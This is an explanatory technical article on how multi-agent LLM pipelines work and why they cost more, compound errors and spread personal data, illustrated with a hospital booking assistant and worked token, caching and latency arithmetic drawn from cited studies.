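# Reliability and Overhead of Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines: Cost, Error Propagation and Privacy

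## What a multi-agent LLM pipeline is and how it runs

A multi-agent LLM pipeline is a program that splits a task among several agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), and passes text or files between them until the task is finished. An LLM is a neural network that takes in text and writes a continuation; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Companies use these pipelines to write and review software, research questions across many sources and answer customers. A pipeline usually costs more than a single agent doing the same task, has more steps where errors can arise and spread, and sends any personal data in the task through more model calls.

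### The model call

In a model call, a program sends text to a model and the model sends text back. Models read and write in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges $8 per million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million it writes, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. All the text a model reads for one call is that call's context. The context window is the limit on its length, which is one million tokens for Fable 5.2. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines the window to include the model's output as well as its input.

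A model call keeps no memory of earlier calls. A chat product appears to remember a conversation because the program behind it resends the whole conversation each time the user adds a message. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* gives an example in which the first request contains only a greeting and has 12 input tokens. The second request contains the greeting, the model's reply and a new question, and has 30.

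OpenAI and Anthropic now offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so the program sends only what is new. Anthropic's version, called message threads, has been in beta since 2 November 2026. Server storage makes requests smaller, but the model still needs the earlier text in its context, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier input tokens with each new request.

### Agents, tools and handoffs

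An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with its own instructions, context and tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, a database query or a booking form. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The surrounding program then runs the function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another request.

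Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three operations. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, which starts out as the task description. Then

αₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(αₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ).

The model, as the decision function π, picks an action αₜ from the history. The environment E returns an observation oₜ, such as a search result. The program appends both to the history, an operation written ⊕, and the next step begins. Even a single agent that takes ten steps makes ten calls, and each call processes nearly all the earlier history again. When the history fills the context window, the program has to cut it.

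A multi-agent pipeline has two or more of these loops. They may all run on the same model, since Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines such a system by its separate conversation contexts, which ordinary code coordinates. By the same logic, an agent that criticises and rewrites its own draft is still one agent, because it has only one loop and one history.

A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Either fixed code or a model can trigger it. Willison's *OpenAI Agents SDK* (2025) describes a software library in which an agent can hand over to another almost as if it were calling a tool. For example, a triage agent can send a customer to a billing agent or a refund agent. The receiving agent has no memory, so it starts with whatever the system sends it, and designs differ greatly in what they send. UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, part of the manual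 for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, describes a default under which the receiving agent sees the whole message history except other agents' standing instructions. By contrast, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a new subagent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sees neither the conversation so far nor the files the main agent has read. It gets a task message from the main agent, its own instructions and usually some standing notes on the project, and it sends back a summary.

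### A hospital assistant in four stages

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that books follow-up visits. A patient who has had knee surgery writes that she needs to come back and can only come in the morning. Four agents handle her message in turn.

1. The record agent has a tool that opens patient records. Its first call requests the record. Its second reads the record, forty pages of it, and writes a summary: surgery on the right knee, orthopaedic follow-up due within six weeks, patient takes a blood thinner, mornings only.
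2. The insurance agent reads the summary, queries the insurer's system and adds that the patient's plan covers the visit at two of the hospital's three clinics.
3. The booking agent reads the summary and the insurance result, looks up free slots, reserves one and reports the date, the place and the reason for the visit.
4. The confirmation agent reads that report and writes the message to the patient.

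The first two agents make two calls each, the booking agent makes three and the confirmation agent makes one, for a total of eight calls and three handoffs. A single agent with all the tools could do the job in five calls: request the record, query the insurer, look up slots, reserve one and write the confirmation. The three extra calls write something for the next agent to read. The patient's wish for a morning slot reaches the booking agent only because the record agent copied it into the summary.

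### Five arrangements

The hospital assistant is a sequential chain. A pipeline's topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which others. Kim and colleagues define four topologies besides the chain by listing the links each one allows. In the table, n is the number of agents, excluding any orchestrator (an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results) and any aggregator (a final step that merges answers).

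| Arrangement | Links | Who reads what |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential chain | n − 1 | Each agent reads what the agent before it passes on |
| Independent parallel agents | n, all leading to the aggregator | Each agent reads the task and nothing from the others; the aggregator reads every answer |
| Orchestrator with subagents | n, each used in both directions | The orchestrator reads the request and every report; a subagent reads its own assignment |
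| Peer debate | n(n − 1), counting each direction | Each agent reads the task and the messages of all the others, round after round |
| Hybrid | n, plus selected links between subagents | As with an orchestrator, except that linked subagents also read each other's messages |

A chain saves no time because each stage waits for the one before. The stages can also pass their output through another agent. For example, when a user of Claude Code asks for two subagents in sequence, the first reports to the main agent, which passes the relevant part of the report to the second.

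When agents work independently, the result depends heavily on how the aggregator merges their answers. If the hospital had three record agents summarise the same record separately, a vote among them might remove an error that only one had made. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the aggregator joined the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of parallel work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites two products from that year, Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro, as examples of several copies of a model solving the same task.

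Anthropic recommends that most developers start with the orchestrator arrangement. Its weakness, according to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), is that anything one subagent finds for another has to go through the orchestrator. If the insurance agent finds that the plan pays only for a particular surgeon, the booking agent receives that fact only if the orchestrator identifies it as important and sends it on.

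A peer debate has no central coordinator. The agents answer, read one another's answers and revise, for a set number of rounds or until they agree. Four agents in a debate have twelve one-way links between them, while a chain of four has three. The hospital might have three agents debate how soon to see a patient who reports swelling, but it wouldn't use a debate to choose an appointment slot.

A hybrid keeps the orchestrator but lets agents send some messages directly to each other, so the insurance agent could tell the booking agent about the surgeon. Claude Code's experimental agent teams are hybrids. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* lists central management, shared tasks and messages between agents among their features.

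These patterns describe only messages, and agents may have other ways to reach the same information. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes a hosted service where each agent has its own conversation history, but all the agents in a session share one file system and one set of login credentials. An agent could therefore read a file that no other agent sent it.

### Why developers use several agents

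One reason to use several agents is to keep contexts separate. Models tend to answer worse as their context fills with material irrelevant to the current step. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent diagnosing a technical fault while each order lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history. If a second agent does the lookup, the first needs to read only a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. The patient's record raises the same problem. A single agent would have all forty pages in its context for four of its five calls, while in the chain only one call reads them.

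Another reason to use several specialist agents is that each one needs fewer tools. In Anthropic's experience, an agent with more than about twenty tools often struggles to pick the right one. Dividing the tools also limits what each agent can do. For example, a booking agent without the record tool cannot use it to open a record.

Parallel work suits tasks with independent parts, such as searching different sections of a large codebase or testing several explanations for a failure. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* lists faster execution as the first advantage. Anthropic considers thoroughness the main gain and warns that a multi-agent run often takes longer overall than a single agent. Both can be true, because parallel agents finish a fixed amount of work sooner, but a pipeline usually does more work than the single agent it replaces.

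Developers also use a second agent to check the first agent's work independently. A verifier that runs a test suite on finished code needs the code and the pass criteria, but not the history of how the code was written, so the handoff loses little useful context. The criteria have to be explicit because, according to Anthropic, a verifier told only to check that the output is good will approve whatever it gets.

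The hospital assistant gains almost nothing from parallel work because each step depends directly on the one before, and OpenAI advises developers to prefer one agent in that case. The remaining reasons to split it up are separate contexts and restricted tools, but the advantage of multiple agents is shrinking there too. Anthropic points to compaction, which condenses old context so that an agent can keep working, and to a search function that loads tool descriptions only when the agent needs them and can cut token use by up to 85%.

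### Subagents as a product

Developers once had to write the code that connected the agents. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer subagents as a product feature. In OpenAI's beta version, for its GPT-5.6 models, a developer enables subagents with one setting in a request. The main agent can then create, message, wait for and interrupt them. By default, up to three can be active at once, with no fixed limit on the total. OpenAI says the "ultra" setting in ChatGPT also works this way. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, subagents are available by default but start only when the user asks for them, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

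Claude Code delegates without needing such a request when a task matches the description of an available subagent. Subagents can start further subagents, up to five levels deep. Since 9 October 2026, an agent on Anthropic's hosted service can also write a program that runs many other agents in phases and passes results from one to the next.

In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, predicted that systems with hard-coded roles and agent counts would be replaced by models that choose for themselves how many agents to start and how to divide the work. These features fulfil much of that prediction, so a single user request may start a pipeline whose topology no developer designed in advance.

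### What the passing of text leads to

However the agents are connected, one call writes text and another call, with no memory of its own, reads it. Cost, errors and privacy risks all arise from this handoff. For example, the insurance and booking agents read the record agent's summary in a total of five calls, and the provider charges for each reading. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. If the summary names the wrong knee, no later agent can check it against the record, and the mistake can reach the patient's confirmation. The summary's mention of a blood thinner also reaches the insurance and booking agents, though neither needs it. Copies may remain in logs as well. Claude Code, for example, keeps its subagents' transcripts for 30 days by default.

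A designer cannot fix cost, error propagation and privacy together just by changing the length of the summary. A shorter summary costs less and reveals less, but it may omit the detail a later agent needs to notice a mistake. Kim and colleagues call this loss part of a "coordination tax", which arises whenever a team compresses shared context into messages. Sending the full record to everyone would restore the detail, but every agent would then read all forty pages, and the hospital would pay for each reading.

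## Why adding agents raises token use, cost and delay

An agent resends its history to the model with each call, so most of the input its user pays for is text the model has already processed. Splitting a job among several agents shortens each history, but the agents may read the same material several times and repeat each other's work. This duplication usually costs more than the shorter histories save.

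### The input tokens of one agent

Suppose an agent makes k calls. Every call starts with a fixed prefix of P tokens: the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the task. After each call the program adds g tokens to the history, namely the model's output and the tool's result. The first call therefore reads P tokens, the second P + g, the third P + 2g and the last P + (k − 1)g. Added together:

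input tokens = kP + g · k(k − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls. The second grows roughly with the square of that number, so doubling the calls means about four times as much rereading.

Suppose the hospital has one agent compare four booking systems, making five calls per system. With k = 20, P = 5,000 and g = 1,000, the agent's input is 100,000 + 190,000 = 290,000 tokens. Its context never exceeds 24,000 tokens, so the model processes each token about twelve times on average.

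Token use can grow steeply over repeated calls. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) looks for ways to make scammers' AI systems waste tokens. In one test, a single agent had to rewrite a program and criticise its own work for 50 rounds. The first five rounds used 6,976 tokens, and the whole run used 1,333,546. Tokens per call stopped rising at round 15 only because every call from then on filled the model's 32,768-token context.

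### The same job with five agents

Now suppose an orchestrator assigns each booking system to a different subagent. The orchestrator makes 6 calls with the same prefix length. It reads whole reports, so we set g = 2,000. Its input is 30,000 + 30,000 = 60,000 tokens.

If the job splits perfectly, each subagent needs 5 calls and reads 25,000 + 10,000 = 35,000 tokens. The four subagents read 140,000 tokens, and the team's total is 200,000. That is 31% less than the single agent used, because no subagent rereads the material on the other three systems.

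Jobs rarely split that well. All four subagents may need the hospital's opening hours, its privacy rules and the manual of its existing record system, and each has to find and read them separately. If the extra reading brings every subagent to 15 calls, each reads 75,000 + 105,000 = 180,000 tokens. The total is 780,000, or 2.7 times the single agent's.

Both teams have five agents, so the difference between 200,000 and 780,000 tokens comes from duplicated context and repeated work. The break-even point lies between 7 calls per subagent (284,000 tokens in total) and 8 (332,000), so the team can repeat about 40% of the work before it uses more tokens than one agent.

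*Position: Scaling LLM Agents Requires Asymptotic Analysis with LLM Primitives* (2025) proposes treating one pass through the model as the basic unit of computation, so that developers can compare ways of dividing a problem without knowing a particular model's details. This helps show how a design's computation grows with the size of the problem. In the hospital's case, though, the single agent ranks better by number of calls, with 20 against the efficient team's 26, even though the team reads fewer tokens.

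Repeated work is common even within one agent. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models as coding agents on 500 real software problems, four times each. The more expensive runs on a given problem had many more repeated views and edits of the same file but were not clearly more accurate. For three of the more expensive models, about half of all file actions were repeats. A single agent at least has its earlier reading in its history, while a subagent normally has no record of what the others have opened.

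### What the messages add

The topology determines how many messages a team sends. In the table, a round is one pass down the chain, one assignment and report per subagent, or one exchange in a debate. As before, n does not count the orchestrator.

| Arrangement | Messages per round | n = 4 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential chain | n − 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Orchestrator with subagents (a star) | 2n | 8 | 20 |
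| All-to-all debate | n(n − 1) | 12 | 90 |

The number of messages grows linearly with the number of agents in a chain or a star, but quadratically in a debate. Debating agents also usually keep earlier rounds in their contexts, so they reread each message in every later round.

Suppose n agents each write m tokens per round for T rounds. If they keep only the latest round, each agent reads nm tokens of debate in every round after the first, and the team reads n²m(T − 1) in total. If they keep all earlier rounds, the total is n²m · T(T − 1)/2, which is T/2 times as much. For four agents that each write 500 tokens per round over five rounds, the debate text alone comes to 32,000 input tokens if they keep only the latest round and 80,000 if they keep all earlier rounds. Eight agents that keep all earlier rounds would read 320,000.

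Measurements agree with the direction of this arithmetic. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that the cost of debate grows faster than linearly with both the number of agents and the number of rounds. *GoAgent* (2026) compared topologies on exam questions and school mathematics problems, and found that fully connected ones, including debate, used far more tokens than sparse ones.

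A peer team that keeps little history can still use few tokens. One such team in *Your Token Is Gone* made 150 calls over 50 rounds and used 304,447 tokens, less than a quarter of the single agent's total. Each round used between 5,023 and 7,251 tokens. A supervised team of four used 866,520. The three systems had different tasks, all designed to waste tokens, so their totals can't be used to rank the architectures, but they do show that a growing history can add more tokens than extra agents.

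The same overhead looks different when a developer fixes the budget in advance. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for the tokens left for reasoning in each call when K agents talk for T rounds under a ceiling of B tokens:

B_eff = max(0, (B − ΣC) / (K · T))

Here C is the number of tokens in an agent's scaffolding (its standing instructions, role headers and repeated message history), and the sum runs over all agents. With a budget of 20,000 tokens and 1,500 tokens of scaffolding per agent, one agent that answers in a single call has 18,500 tokens for reasoning. Four agents over five rounds have (20,000 − 6,000)/20 = 700 tokens per call. Holding C at 1,500 understates the team's overhead, because the repeated history makes C larger with every round.

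### Measured multiples

In June 2025, Anthropic wrote in a post quoted by Willison that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Both figures use an ordinary chat as the baseline, so they suggest that a multi-agent system uses a little under four times as many tokens as a single agent, but Anthropic did not present these averages as a test on matched tasks. A longer excerpt in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* includes Anthropic's conclusion that a task has to be valuable enough to pay for the extra tokens, and that work in which all agents need the same context was a poor fit.

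Anthropic's later range of 3 to 10 times is the better guide because it comes from comparing teams with single agents on equivalent tasks. The company attributes the increase to duplicated context, messages between agents and handoff summaries. In one experiment, it divided software work among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, and the team spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. A plausible amount of repetition can produce such multiples. In the hospital's example, the team would use 3 times the single agent's tokens if each subagent made about 16 calls, and 10 times if each made about 33, compared with 5 calls each in the perfect split.

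Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTaxo*, looked for duplicated tokens in such teams by sorting agents into planners, reasoners and verifiers and tracing the text that passed between them. They single out the duplication between reasoner and verifier, which occurs when the system feeds a reasoner's output back in as input for validation. They call the cost of duplicated tokens a "communication tax". According to He and colleagues, *AgentTaxo* found two to three input tokens for every output token in a linear, a flat and a hierarchical framework.

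In *Tokenomics*, Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026) ran ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a small software company, on 30 programming tasks with GPT-5. Code review, in which a programmer agent and a reviewer agent pass the code back and forth, took 59.4% of the tokens on average, compared with 8.6% for writing the initial code. Input made up 6.9% of the tokens in the coding stage, 51.4% in review and 80.2% in documentation, where the agents read a lot of finished code and write little.

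The overall ratio of about two input tokens per output token is only weak evidence for the communication tax that Salim and Khatoonabadi infer from it. According to He and colleagues, the single coding agents that Bai and colleagues tested had more than 150 input tokens for each output token. Under the formula, input grows with the square of the number of calls, while output grows only in proportion to it, so a high share of input is a sign of long histories, whether or not there is a team. Measuring what the team adds requires running the same task with one agent, and ChatDev's 30 runs had no such comparison.

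Even a direct comparison needs repeated runs. In Bai and colleagues' data, the most expensive of four runs on the same problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as much. A test with one run per system could therefore report a doubling in cost that was due to chance. Models also predict their own token use poorly. When Bai and colleagues asked them for estimates before starting, the estimates were systematically too low and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. An orchestrator has no better forecast when it decides how many subagents to start.

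Studies also count tokens differently. *The Verifier Tax* (2026), which adds checking steps to customer-service agents, sums the input and output of every call, so text that a model reads ten times counts ten times. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), on agents that prove software correct, counts each block of text once. For the hospital's single agent, the first method gives 290,000 input tokens and the second gives 24,000. The second figure is closer to what the agent costs with caching.

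### How providers bill repeated input

When a model processes a context, the server computes intermediate results for every token. A provider can store these results and reuse them if the next request starts with exactly the same text, which it then bills as cached input at a lower rate. An agent's successive calls are well suited to caching because each one repeats the previous call and adds text at the end.

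When a subagent's report arrives in the orchestrator's context, the provider has to process it as new input, even though one of its models has just written it. The provider can't reuse the intermediate results from writing the report because they depend on all the text that came before it. As He and colleagues explain, the same passage after a different opening gives different intermediate results.

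*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* estimates that in a loop of ten calls, cache reads add about 50% to the price of reading the text once. Each call rereads half the final input on average, so the estimate implies that cached input costs one tenth of the normal price. The table applies that ratio to the hospital's three cases at Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, and excludes output costs.

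| | New input | Repeated input | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 20 calls | 24,000 | 266,000 | $2.32 | $0.40 |
| Team, 5 calls per subagent | 51,000 | 149,000 | $1.60 | $0.53 |
| Team, 15 calls per subagent | 91,000 | 689,000 | $6.24 | $1.28 |

Caching lowers the cost of both the single agent and the teams, but the single agent's cost falls by the largest proportion. Without caching, the efficient team costs 31% less than the single agent, but with caching it costs 30% more. The inefficient team costs 2.7 times as much as the single agent without caching and 3.2 times as much with it. Splitting the job reduces repeated input, which caching makes cheap, but adds new input at full price because each agent starts its own history.

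Billing details also affect these figures. Anthropic and some other providers charge extra to store text in the cache. This surcharge applies to new input, and the teams have more of it. If the four subagents have identical prefixes, they may be able to share one cached copy, which would reduce the efficient team's bill to $0.42. Cached text also expires, so if an orchestrator waits too long for its subagents, its own history may be billed at full price again.

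Output makes up more of the cost once input is cheap. At 300 output tokens per call and $40 per million, output costs $0.24 for the single agent and $0.79 for the larger team, which makes 66 calls. In longer runs, input again becomes the larger cost. Bai and colleagues found that input dominated the cost of their coding agents even with caching.

### Delay

A single agent's delay is the sum of the times its steps take. *Timely Machine* (2026) defines each step's time as generation time plus tool time, and notes that total time is therefore no longer proportional to the number of tokens. For example, a search that takes a minute and returns one line uses almost no tokens.

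The longest chain of dependent steps determines how long a team takes. Suppose each call in the hospital's example takes ten seconds, including tool time. The single agent needs 200 seconds. In the efficient team, the four subagents run in parallel, so the longest chain consists of the orchestrator's 6 calls and one subagent's 5, which take 110 seconds. If each subagent makes 15 calls instead, the chain grows to 21 calls and takes 210 seconds. The team is then 10 seconds slower than the single agent, which fits Anthropic's observation that teams often take longer overall.

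This assumes that all four subagents finish together, but the orchestrator normally has to wait for the slowest. If each subagent has a 10% chance of running late, independently of the others, at least one of four will be late in 34% of runs, and at least one of ten in 65%.

Agents run late quite often. In *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) timed several single-agent designs using Llama 3.1 models from 2024 on rented Google Cloud servers. In a chatbot workload, 95% of answers arrived within 9.7 seconds. The corresponding figure was 20.7 seconds for an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia and 50.8 seconds for one that shopped on a simulated website. When the researchers allowed the agents more steps, average delay levelled off but the 95th percentile kept rising, because a few hard cases used up every step available. A team that waits for all its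 agents to finish has to wait for these slow cases too.

In the same measurements, the model accounted for 69.4% of the delay and the tools for 30.2%. The two are hard to overlap because each step depends on the result of the one before. Even a design that began running tools while the model was still planning overlapped only 18.2% of the total time. Caching reduces delay much less than it reduces cost. It cut the time the model spent reading its input by 60.1%, but total model time by only 15.7%, because writing output takes far longer than reading input.

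Parallel calls can still improve accuracy and reduce delay when the task allows them. The LATS agent explores several possible next steps and keeps the promising ones. When Kim, Shin and colleagues let it try 16 branches at each step instead of 1, its accuracy rose by 14.4 percentage points and its average delay fell by 196 seconds because it found good answers sooner. However, it made many more simultaneous calls.

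Providers limit how many requests and tokens a customer may send per minute, and a team making simultaneous calls reaches the limit sooner than one agent does. Under a limit of 200,000 input tokens per minute that counts cached text, the 780,000-token team would need close to four minutes however many subagents it ran at once. A company with its own servers has no such limit, but its agents compete for the same processors. Kim, Shin and colleagues found that serving many agent requests together, instead of one after another, raised the number completed per second by a factor of 25 for the Wikipedia agent and 6.2 for the shopping agent. Average delay went up 2.1 times. Serving requests together therefore lets the server's operator handle more work but makes an orchestrator wait longer for its last subagent.

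### Energy and server load

One server in these tests could sustain 6.4 chatbot requests per second, but only 2.6 from the Wikipedia agent and 1.2 from the shopping agent. The agents' rates depended on caching, which raised their throughput 5.6 times on average and the chatbot's by 3%. Agents that used tools also needed on average three times as much processor memory per request as a model answering in a single call, because the server must hold the intermediate results for their long contexts.

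Kim, Shin and colleagues compared the energy used by single-turn chat answers with that used by two agents answering Wikipedia questions: LATS, and Reflexion, which reviews its failed attempts and tries again. Each agent was set up for its highest accuracy. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a chat answer used 0.32 watt-hours of processor energy, LATS used 22.76 and Reflexion used 41.53. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 2.55, 158.48 and 348.41. The agents used 62 to 136 times as much energy as a chat answer.

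These figures are probably overestimates for a busy commercial service. The researchers measured one request at a time, but their own throughput results show that the same processor can do much more work when it handles requests together. The chat answers also came from a different and easier set of questions. The agents tested were single agents rather than teams, and each made many calls, with LATS averaging 71 per request.

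Energy use doesn't closely follow token count, either. With caching on, reading input took 4.7% of processor time across the agents, and writing output took 74.1%. In some tests, the processor sat idle for up to 54.5% of the run while a tool worked. A team whose extra tokens are mostly cached input may therefore add less to electricity use than its token count suggests, but long messages between agents add more.

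## Ways to lower the cost and what each gives up

A developer can lower a team's bill by removing agents or the links between them, shortening messages, using the team only for hard tasks, or not reprocessing shared text. The bill often falls by a smaller percentage than the amount of communication does, and some of these methods reduce accuracy.

### Removing links and agents

*Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced AgentPrune, which finds messages a team of agents can do without. It gives every link between agents an adjustable weight, including links that carry messages over to the next round. The team works through a few sample questions while AgentPrune raises the weights of links that appear in successful runs. AgentPrune then deletes a fixed share of the links, lowest weights first, and the team uses the remaining links from then on.

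The main tests used five agents running on GPT-4, a model from 2023. With AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, pruning cut the input tokens for a set of short programming problems by 36%. The cost fell by only 17%, from $8.83 to $7.34, because output tokens cost more than input tokens and their number rose slightly. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 86.7%. With GPTSwarm, a framework that searches for a good topology, pruning cut the cost of a set of school mathematics problems from $234.76 to $57.17, and accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points. Part of that saving probably comes from searching less, because GPTSwarm's cost includes its search. On exam questions, pruning GPTSwarm halved the cost and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

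Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested links between agents one at a time. They ran a team five times with a link and five times without it, and compared how often the answers were right and how much they varied. They trained a small model on these results to choose which links and agents to keep for a new question. All the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

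| Removed | Tokens saved | Average accuracy on six tests | Accuracy on coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| 75% of links | 5.3% | 90.1% | 89.4% |
| 25% of links and 20% of agents | 25.1% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| 25% of links and 40% of agents | 42.6% | 88.7% | 81.9% |

Removing three quarters of the links between agents saved little because every agent still read the question and wrote its own answer. Removing an agent saves all of its calls, but removing too many hurt performance on coding tasks, perhaps because the agents' different roles complement each other there.

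These savings do not account for the runs used in preparation. A team with six links needs 2,400 preparatory runs for each type of task if it does ten runs per link on each of 40 sample questions. If pruning then saves a quarter of each run, the team must handle about 9,600 tasks of that type before the savings offset the preparation.

Removing links between agents at random is risky. Zhang and colleagues found that removing 10% to 30% of the links in a fully connected team this way could improve its accuracy, but in Li and colleagues' tests random removal usually made answers worse. Li and colleagues started with topologies that another method had already optimised, so those teams probably had fewer unnecessary links.

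Other recent methods prune in larger units. *GoAgent* connects ready-made groups of agents instead of individuals, and used 17% fewer tokens than the best competing method. *CONCAT* (2026), which needs no task-specific training, groups agents that gave the same answer and lets only the most confident one in each group continue the discussion. It then removes the links between the remaining agents that it predicts will be least useful. An agent with a better argument for its group's answer therefore drops out if another agent in the group is more confident.

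A message that is redundant in most runs may expose a mistake in another. One of Li and colleagues' test questions was which worker uses a "paddy wagon". In the full team, one agent linked the phrase to the police, and the team correctly answered "police officer". The pruned team, which used 13.5% fewer tokens, no longer had that agent. Another agent took the phrase to mean a wagon for unmilled rice and passed this reading to another agent, which adopted it. The final agent chose "rice farmer", although two agents working independently had chosen "police officer".

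A pruned team can also correctly answer a question that the full team got wrong. On a question about deleted phone apps, the full team confused apps with files and the pruned team did not. However, the agent that first confused them was still on the pruned team and didn't repeat the mistake. The runs were independent samples, so neither case proves that pruning changed the answer. Still, a message that matters in one run out of a hundred barely affects average accuracy, so a method that uses averages to decide what to prune is likely to delete it.

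### Shorter messages and fewer rounds

*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) points out that pruning links does not make the remaining messages any cheaper. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) therefore restricts what a message may contain. An agent passes on its action, the current state of the task and any result that others can reuse, but not the reasoning behind them. The hospital's booking agent would report the slot it reserved and leave out its comparison of the alternatives. The paper reports that these shorter messages achieve results comparable to full messages with far fewer tokens.

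In the example of four subagents comparing booking systems, if the orchestrator's history grows by 500 tokens per call instead of 2,000, the orchestrator's input falls from 60,000 tokens to 37,500. The efficient team's total input falls from 200,000 tokens to 177,500, and the input cost with caching falls from $0.53 to $0.46. The saving is modest because the subagents' own work accounts for most of the input.

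A summary can leave out important details that its writer wrongly treated as unimportant. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics debate in which one of three agents found the correct answer, 55. The summariser reported only that the agents' results were inconsistent. In the next round, the agent that had been right could no longer see its own solution and answered 28.

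Stopping a debate early saves a disproportionate number of tokens because the agents read the longest histories in the last rounds. If four agents each write 500 tokens per round and keep the full history, stopping after three rounds instead of five cuts the debate text they read from 80,000 tokens to 24,000. A common rule is to stop when the agents agree, but agents running on the same model can share a misconception. On a medical question in Li and colleagues' tests, every agent that chose an option chose the same wrong enzyme, so a consensus rule would have ended the discussion with that answer.

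### Sending only hard tasks to the team

A router estimates how hard each task is before any agent starts. Gao and colleagues had a language model score the difficulty, and sent tasks above a threshold to a team and the rest to a single agent. If a share p of tasks goes to the team, the average cost per task is

C_rater + p · C_team + (1 − p) · C_single.

On a mix of school and competition mathematics, the router was 2% more accurate than the team alone, at half the cost. But it routes each problem based only on the question, so a hard problem that looks easy goes to the single agent.

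A cascade avoids this guess by having the single agent try every task and sending only the tasks that fail a check to the team. If a share q of tasks fails, the average cost is C_single + q · C_team. When q is below 1 − C_single/C_team, this is cheaper than always using the team. The table gives Gao and colleagues' results with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The token counts are averages per task, with each output token counted twice to reflect its higher price.

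| Test | Accuracy: single / team / cascade | Tokens: single / team / cascade |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.0% / 93.6% / 94.8% | 526 / 8,837 / 1,056 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 90.2% / 93.3% / 94.5% | 517 / 2,101 / 722 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 25.0% / 38.3% / 38.3% | 4,010 / 81,159 / 64,879 |
| Hard programming (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 22.3% / 23.0% / 32.4% | 604 / 3,144 / 3,046 |

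The cascade used 88% fewer tokens than the team on school mathematics but only 3% fewer on hard programming, where the single agent failed so often that most tasks used both systems. Tasks that use both also take longer, because the team starts only after the single agent has finished.

The figures assume an almost perfect check of the single agent's answers. On AIME the single agent failed 75% of the problems, and the reported total equals 4,010 + 0.75 × 81,159, so the check must have sent every wrong answer and no right ones to the team. A thorough test suite can come close to this for a program. Mathematics problems normally come without an answer to check against, though, and a weaker check would accept some wrong solutions and send some right ones to the team.

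A developer can also keep all the agents and pay for a stronger model only for those where it helps most. Gao and colleagues asked each agent to state its confidence, then gave higher scores to agents that reported high confidence in runs that succeeded and low confidence in runs that failed. In a test with three agents, upgrading the lowest-scoring one improved accuracy more than upgrading either of the others.

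### Reusing a model's internal state

The intermediate results that a provider caches are called the key-value (KV) cache. For every token, each layer of the model stores a key, used to compute the token's relevance to later tokens, and a value, which holds the information passed to them. Both depend on the earlier text, so ordinary caching cannot reuse a message's keys and values when the message comes after different instructions in another agent's context. The keys also encode each token's position, which shifts if those instructions differ in length.

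Ye, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *KVCOMM*, estimate the correction instead of processing the message again:

1. The system computes the state of each agent's fixed instructions in advance, and the state of each shared message on its own.
2. For some early messages, it also processes the text in each agent's full context and stores the difference between the two states. These stored examples are called anchors.
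3. When a new message arrives, the system looks for anchors of sufficient length with similar content.
4. It adjusts the keys to the new position and adds a weighted average of the anchors' differences to the keys and values.
5. The agent starts writing from the corrected state. If no anchors are similar enough, the system processes the text normally and stores it as a new anchor.

With five connected agents running Llama 3.1 8B, reusing earlier agents' work cut the last agent's wait for its first output token from about 430 milliseconds to 55. The first agent gained almost nothing because it had no earlier work to reuse. Accuracy with five agents fell from 81.7% to 79.6% on school mathematics and did not change on exam questions. On competition mathematics, accuracy with four agents running a different model fell from 17.5% to 8.3%. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the anchors taking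 up memory, which leaves each agent less room to write.

The method doesn't speed up the generation of output. At the 21 milliseconds per output token measured in the test, a 512-token message takes almost 11 seconds, so the saving shortens the last agent's turn by about 3%. Long contexts can eliminate even that saving. With 4,000-token contexts and four agents, the system needed 95 gigabytes of memory, and moving stored state in and out of the graphics processor took 1.3 seconds per agent, while the same model can process 3,000 tokens from scratch in 0.43 seconds. All the agents must also run identical copies of one model.

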